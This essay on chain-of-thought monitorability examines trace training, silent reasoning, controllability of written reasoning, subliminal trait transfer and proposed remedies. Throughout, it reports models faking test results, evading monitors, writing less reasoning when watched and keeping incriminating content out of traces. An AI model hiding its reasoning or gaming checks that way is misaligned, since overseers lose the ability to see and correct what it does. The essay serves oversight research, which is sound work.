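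In July 2025, 41 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere made the case for this kind of monitoring in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). The paper gives two reasons why it can work. A model may be unable to do a hard task without writing out its reasoning, because a long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text (necessity). A model may also write out its reasoning from habit when it doesn't have to (propensity). Monitoring that relies on necessity is more robust, since a habit can change with the next round of training.

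Neither reason guarantees that people can understand the text. In principle, a model could use ordinary words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because pretraining on human text gives them a strong tendency to use words as people do. Models caught misbehaving have often written plain statements such as "Let's hack".

Reinforcement learning usually scores only the final answer, so a model gains nothing by hiding thoughts that would look bad. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that OpenAI hid the traces of its first reasoning model from users mainly to preserve this, since showing them would have put the company under pressure to make them presentable. Stopping competitors from distilling the model was a secondary reason.

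Fine-tuning on traces removes part of this protection, because every token of the trace has its own term in the loss. Whoever selects the traces therefore decides what the student's reasoning will look like. DeepSeek removed traces that mixed languages, which probably made its students easier to read. A developer who removed every trace that mentions cheating would teach the student not to mention it, and the student might still cheat. Korbak and colleagues list direct supervision of the chain of thought among the main threats to monitoring. They mean supervision through rewards, but choosing traces for fine-tuning could have a similar effect.

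### Measuring monitorability

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability broadly, as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and any other evidence. CoT monitorability is the part that depends on written reasoning.

To put a number on it, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, built 13 evaluations for OpenAI, of three kinds. In some, they change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and ask a monitor whether the change affected the model's answer. In others, the problem has only a few possible solution paths, and the monitor has to identify the one the model took. The rest use a property that a program can check independently, such as whether the model's code cheats, and the monitor has to predict it. They score the monitor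 with

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and works honestly in another 100. A monitor that catches 90 of the cheating runs and wrongly flags 5 of the honest ones scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. A monitor that flags every run catches all the cheating but scores 1 × 0 = 0. A monitor that flags runs at random scores at most 0.25 on average.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, a monitor did much better with the chain of thought than with only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor, and two of the company's large reinforcement learning runs did not materially reduce monitorability. However, the traces revealed very little on one set of tasks testing sycophancy, the tendency to tell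 people what they want to hear.

OpenAI also trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied about a hundredfold, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning data. A small model that reasoned at length could roughly match a large one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. But the small model cost more to run and was slightly less capable, a trade-off OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The company trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

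### More traces usually mean more writing

The first premise is probably true. Student models keep improving with larger and better trace collections, and pretraining on reasoning data gave gains that later fine-tuning didn't match. Traces cost less than expert-written solutions, and web crawls now pick them up even when nobody intends it. Hiding a model's traces stops rivals from copying them, but its owner can still train on them. Outsiders can't tell how fast traces are growing as a share of the leading companies' training data.

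It is much less certain that this training lets models do more without writing out their reasoning. Small networks can learn to multiply without written steps when their trainers remove the steps gradually, but ordinary trace training keeps the steps in. The no-CoT time horizon also fell further behind the horizon with written reasoning as trace training spread. The summary of the lifecycle study by Pachocki and colleagues doesn't link the ability to work without written reasoning to model-generated data.

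Trace training also makes models' thinking easier to read in one way, because it teaches them to write out their reasoning. Nearly all the trace-trained models in Kou and colleagues' comparison began to write "wait" habitually. Longer reasoning gave OpenAI's monitors more information to use. After Ren and colleagues trained a model on long mathematics traces, it more often reasoned its way into answering harmful requests, but it did so in writing that an overseer could read.

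The habit of writing out reasoning makes a model easier to read only if the reasoning it writes is related to how it reaches its answers. In the maze experiments, student models produced correct routes after traces that did not lead to those routes. A student could in principle learn to write long, fluent reasoning that has little effect on its answers. Korbak and colleagues suggest testing for this by altering a trace and checking whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the model is mostly not relying on the trace.

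So the evidence doesn't support the second premise as a general claim about trace training. A weaker version, that traces add to silent ability only by improving the base model, is easier to defend.

### How much thinking has to be written

Models are getting better at silent reasoning whatever the cause, so the third premise still needs an answer. The usual reply is that dangerous tasks take many steps. Sabotaging a research project unnoticed, for example, would require planning, keeping track of what others know, and revising the plan when something went wrong. A transformer can't carry out that many steps in sequence between two tokens. Korbak and colleagues expect this to hold for many of the most severe risks, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection.

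The amount of reasoning that models can do without writing it down has grown quickly, though. In December 2026, AISI published results on recent models. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested before got beyond about 6 minutes. A forum post, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts the model's time horizon without written steps at probably 15 to 40 minutes on the broader set of questions behind the June 2026 trend.

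Going from 40 minutes to an eight-hour working day would take about 3.6 doublings, since 480 / 40 = 12 and log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6. At the rate measured in June, one doubling every 373 days, that is about three years and eight months. Astra was far ahead of that rate, so the estimate could easily be too long. A problem that takes a person 40 minutes may also depend more on knowledge and pattern recognition than on many steps in a row, so the 40-minute figure doesn't translate directly into 40 minutes of silent planning.

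A better objection to the reply is that overseers need to see the misbehaviour, which may take much less reasoning than the task around it. A coding agent may work for hours on a program and need only a moment to decide to fake a test result. The trace would have to include the hours of work, but it might not include the decision. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a trace can contain all the reasoning a hard task requires and still leave out the incriminating part. They also expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models do more in their activations. So the length of a task gives overseers some protection when the misbehaviour itself takes a lot of thought, but little when it is a small choice within honest work.

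The measured trend is consistent with that concern. AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI also found that recent models evade monitors in simulated tests more often than earlier ones did. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for behaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

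Pachocki had reached a similar conclusion about OpenAI's models in September. He gives three reasons why the company can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and the use of tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions, which blurs the line around the reasoning it leaves alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
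- Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

None of these is trace training, although trace training could contribute to the last two. OpenAI also told reporters that it had not intended Astra to write out less of its reasoning (Mills, 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*).

### Whether silent reasoning keeps human concepts

Silent reasoning would worry overseers less if it resembled what a person would have written, and there is some reason to hope it does. A model trained on human-readable steps has to predict words such as "remainder" or "contradiction" at the right moments, and the simplest way to do that may be to represent the same ideas internally. To get from Dallas to its state capital, Austin, Claude 3.5 Haiku used features for Texas, the same intermediate step a person would take. Llama's base model already had a direction in its activations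 that preceded backtracking, and trace training connected that direction to backtracking in writing.

Arithmetic is the main counterexample. Haiku described carrying the 1 but added using a rough estimate and a rule about last digits, and Nikankin and colleagues traced the arithmetic of other models to large collections of narrow rules. A researcher could still describe each of those rules in words, but someone who searched the activations for carrying would have wrongly concluded that the model wasn't adding.

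These examples come from ordinary models answering short questions. A model trained to reason at length in its activations would be under less pressure to keep to human concepts, because its intermediate steps would never have to become words. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models trained only for results drifted away from readable English, even though they still had to write. Training on human-readable traces should slow any such drift, since it keeps rewarding ordinary language. Nobody has shown that this effect extends to steps the model leaves unwritten. One test would be to train a probe on activations recorded while a model writes a step, then check whether the probe can detect that step when the model answers directly.

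### Control over what the model writes

A model that has to write its reasoning may still be able to choose its words. CoT controllability measures this by giving the model a problem and an instruction about its reasoning, such as to use only lower-case letters or avoid a certain word. The model passes if its reasoning follows the instruction.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) tested whether 13 models could control their written reasoning, for example by keeping a given word out of it. None scored above 15.4%. The models often wrote that they were failing but kept failing, and telling them that they were being monitored raised scores only slightly. In one small Olmo model, controllability fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. OpenAI considers the low scores good because a model that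 can't keep a word out of its reasoning will probably also struggle to hide a plan.

Later OpenAI models have much higher scores.

| Model | Instructions followed | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | OpenAI's public test suite |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.0% | OpenAI's public test suite |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.4% | OpenAI's public test suite |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% | Traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | Traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens |
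| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | Traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens |

The scores in the upper and lower halves of the table aren't comparable, because models lose control over their reasoning as it gets longer and only the lower half fixes the length. Within the lower half, the rise from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, which Forkast also reports, is too large for the choice of test to explain. AISI saw the same pattern in its own tests of recent models, but found that they still struggle to keep content out of their reasoning when it runs to tens of thousands of words.

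Trace training has a clearer link to this ability than to silent reasoning. In a study published by the evaluation organization METR in April 2026, Nishimura-Gasparian had four open models write reasoning traces. Programs and another model then edited the traces to follow an instruction, such as putting everything in capitals or translating it into another language. After fine-tuning on just 240 edited traces, the models followed an average of 8.8% of the instructions in OpenAI's test suite, up from 2.9%. One type of instruction in the test suite was very similar to one in the training data, but excluding it reduced the gain only from 5.9 to 5.0 percentage points.

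Training on 240 synthetic traces, about 100,000 to 300,000 tokens, tripled the score, although it stayed low. Nishimura-Gasparian thinks the ability was latent in the models, since so little training brought it out. Leading developers probably wouldn't train for it on purpose, but they might do so by accident, for example by fine-tuning on traces that a teacher model wrote in a set language or within a word limit. That would fit the lifecycle study's finding that model-generated data can increase controllability.

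Higher controllability doesn't by itself mean lower monitorability. Nishimura-Gasparian did not show that the fine-tuned models became harder to monitor. AISI tested models that were explicitly told what to leave out, so it is unclear how often a model would do this unprompted. OpenAI did find both changes in Astra, which, according to its system card, controls its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The company saw no evidence of steganography (hiding messages in ordinary-looking text).

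Models may also write less reasoning when there are signs that it is being monitored. 凤凰网 describes an OpenAI test in which agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after they learned that they were being monitored. One of Gemini 4 Argon's traces included a remark that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Public discussion of monitoring is part of new models' training data, so developers can't expect to keep monitoring secret from them.

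### Traits that pass through harmless traces

Overseers also read traces before training to decide whether they are fit to teach a student model. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that this check can fail. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. This student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher with no such preference had no comparable effect.

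Harmful traits passed from teacher to student just as the owl preference did. The researchers used a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the student's training data, but the student still gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers. They repeated the test with reasoning traces for GSM8K problems, keeping only traces that had the right answer and that a strict grader found innocuous. The student still became more misaligned.

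The effect mostly appeared only when the teacher and student shared a base model. Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps explain why. Suppose both start from weights θ₀, and training has moved the teacher by a small amount Δ_T. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs change with its weights. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, it moves by

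Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

where η is the step size. The dot product of the two movements is

Δ_S · Δ_T = η ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher's weights or at right angles to that direction, and never away, whatever the inputs. Imitating the teacher on lists of numbers can therefore pull the student partly towards everything else the teacher has learned. If the student and teacher have different base models, J is different and the argument no longer applies. The proof covers one small step, but fine-tuning takes thousands, so the experiments are needed to show that the effect persists over a full training run.

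Many of the student models described earlier should be fairly safe by this account, because they were built on different bases from their teachers. DeepSeek trained Qwen and Llama models on traces from R1, and s1 trained a Qwen model on traces from Gemini. The risk is greater when a company trains a model on traces from an earlier version built on the same base. STaR works this way, and DeepSeek did the same when it trained R1 on traces from a partly trained version of R1.

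Later studies disagree about how robust the effect is. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to a small share of tokens at which teachers with different biases would have written different things. Excluding those tokens from the loss mostly prevented the transfer, as did small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts. But *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that a deliberately planted trait spread between different models and survived paraphrasing of the whole dataset. Until researchers understand why these results differ, a developer has to examine the teacher as well as its traces, because clean traces don't show that the teacher was safe to copy.

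### Whether other evidence can replace it

The fourth premise depends on what overseers can do once the traces become less informative. In OpenAI's measurements, monitoring actions alone was a poor substitute for reading the reasoning. Extra thinking time also helped the monitor more when it could read the reasoning. The proposed remedies are meant to keep the traces informative, find the same information elsewhere, or limit how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

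Training a model to write informative traces is the most direct idea, and a risky one. Baker and colleagues found that penalizing a model for suspicious thoughts can teach it to stop writing them while it goes on misbehaving. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, try to avoid this by rewarding information instead of good appearances. Let Y be the model's output, Z its trace and Q the question. The information that the trace gives about the output is

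I(Y; Z | Q) = H(Y | Q) − H(Y | Q, Z)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a model cheats on 20% of tasks, an overseer who can't see the trace has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether it cheated this time. A trace that always settles the question supplies all 0.72 bits, and one that reads the same in both cases supplies none. Some information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, because the monitor also has to be able to extract it.

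Anwar and colleagues tested two rewards. One rewards the model when a monitor judges its output correctly, which requires a correct label for each training case. The other rewards the model directly for being informative and needs no labels. Both improved the monitor's accuracy in several environments and kept the traces from degenerating, even in training that also penalized the model for what the monitor caught. This is good early evidence that some pressure on the trace can help. But the approach breaks the rule OpenAI has tried to follow of leaving the reasoning unsupervised, and it hasn't been shown to work on a model as capable as Astra. A model with good control over its reasoning might learn to be informative only about the things the reward covers.

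Asking a model follow-up questions can make it easier to monitor without any training. OpenAI asked its models questions such as whether they had used a hint, with their earlier reasoning still in the context. This helped especially when the models had reasoned only briefly. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning they wrote before answering the follow-up question, rather than from the answer itself, so the method still relies on models reasoning candidly in writing. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

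Reading a model's activations wouldn't depend on what it writes. Researchers have used probes to read planned steps in school word problems and future moves in chess, and Pachocki hopes to train monitors that use both the chain of thought and the network's internals. But so far, researchers have mostly found things they already knew to look for. Training a probe also requires examples in which the hidden fact is known, and a developer may have few real examples of a model secretly planning something. Written traces could supply some of these examples while they still show the model's reasoning openly, which is a reason to start collecting activations alongside them now.

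Publishing measurements would show which development choices make models harder to read, though it wouldn't make any model easier to read. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to report monitorability in system cards and consider it when deciding what to train and release. A developer could go back to an earlier version if monitorability fell during training. OpenAI has promised to report controllability for its new frontier models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Constantin reports that the EU's code of practice has developers file this kind of report with the AI Office. The measurements still need work. Astra has nearly saturated the question set behind the June no-CoT trend, and its horizon on that set could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. Separating the effect of traces from everything else would also require developers to publish how much of their training data consisted of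 traces and who wrote them.

A limit on serial depth would directly affect whether a model needs to write out its reasoning. Regulators or developers could cap the number of layers that information passes through before the model has to write a readable token, counting every repeat of a looped block and every step that feeds activations back in place of text. The die experiments showed that depth matters. A cap is also easier to check than most safety promises, because it depends on the network's design and not on what the network has learned.

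Such a cap might do little to slow gradual gains in what models can do without written reasoning, since most of those gains since GPT-4 came without much added depth. But it would rule out designs that run the same layers dozens of times or think for thousands of steps in activations, which are the most likely to let a model carry out a long plan without writing any of it down.
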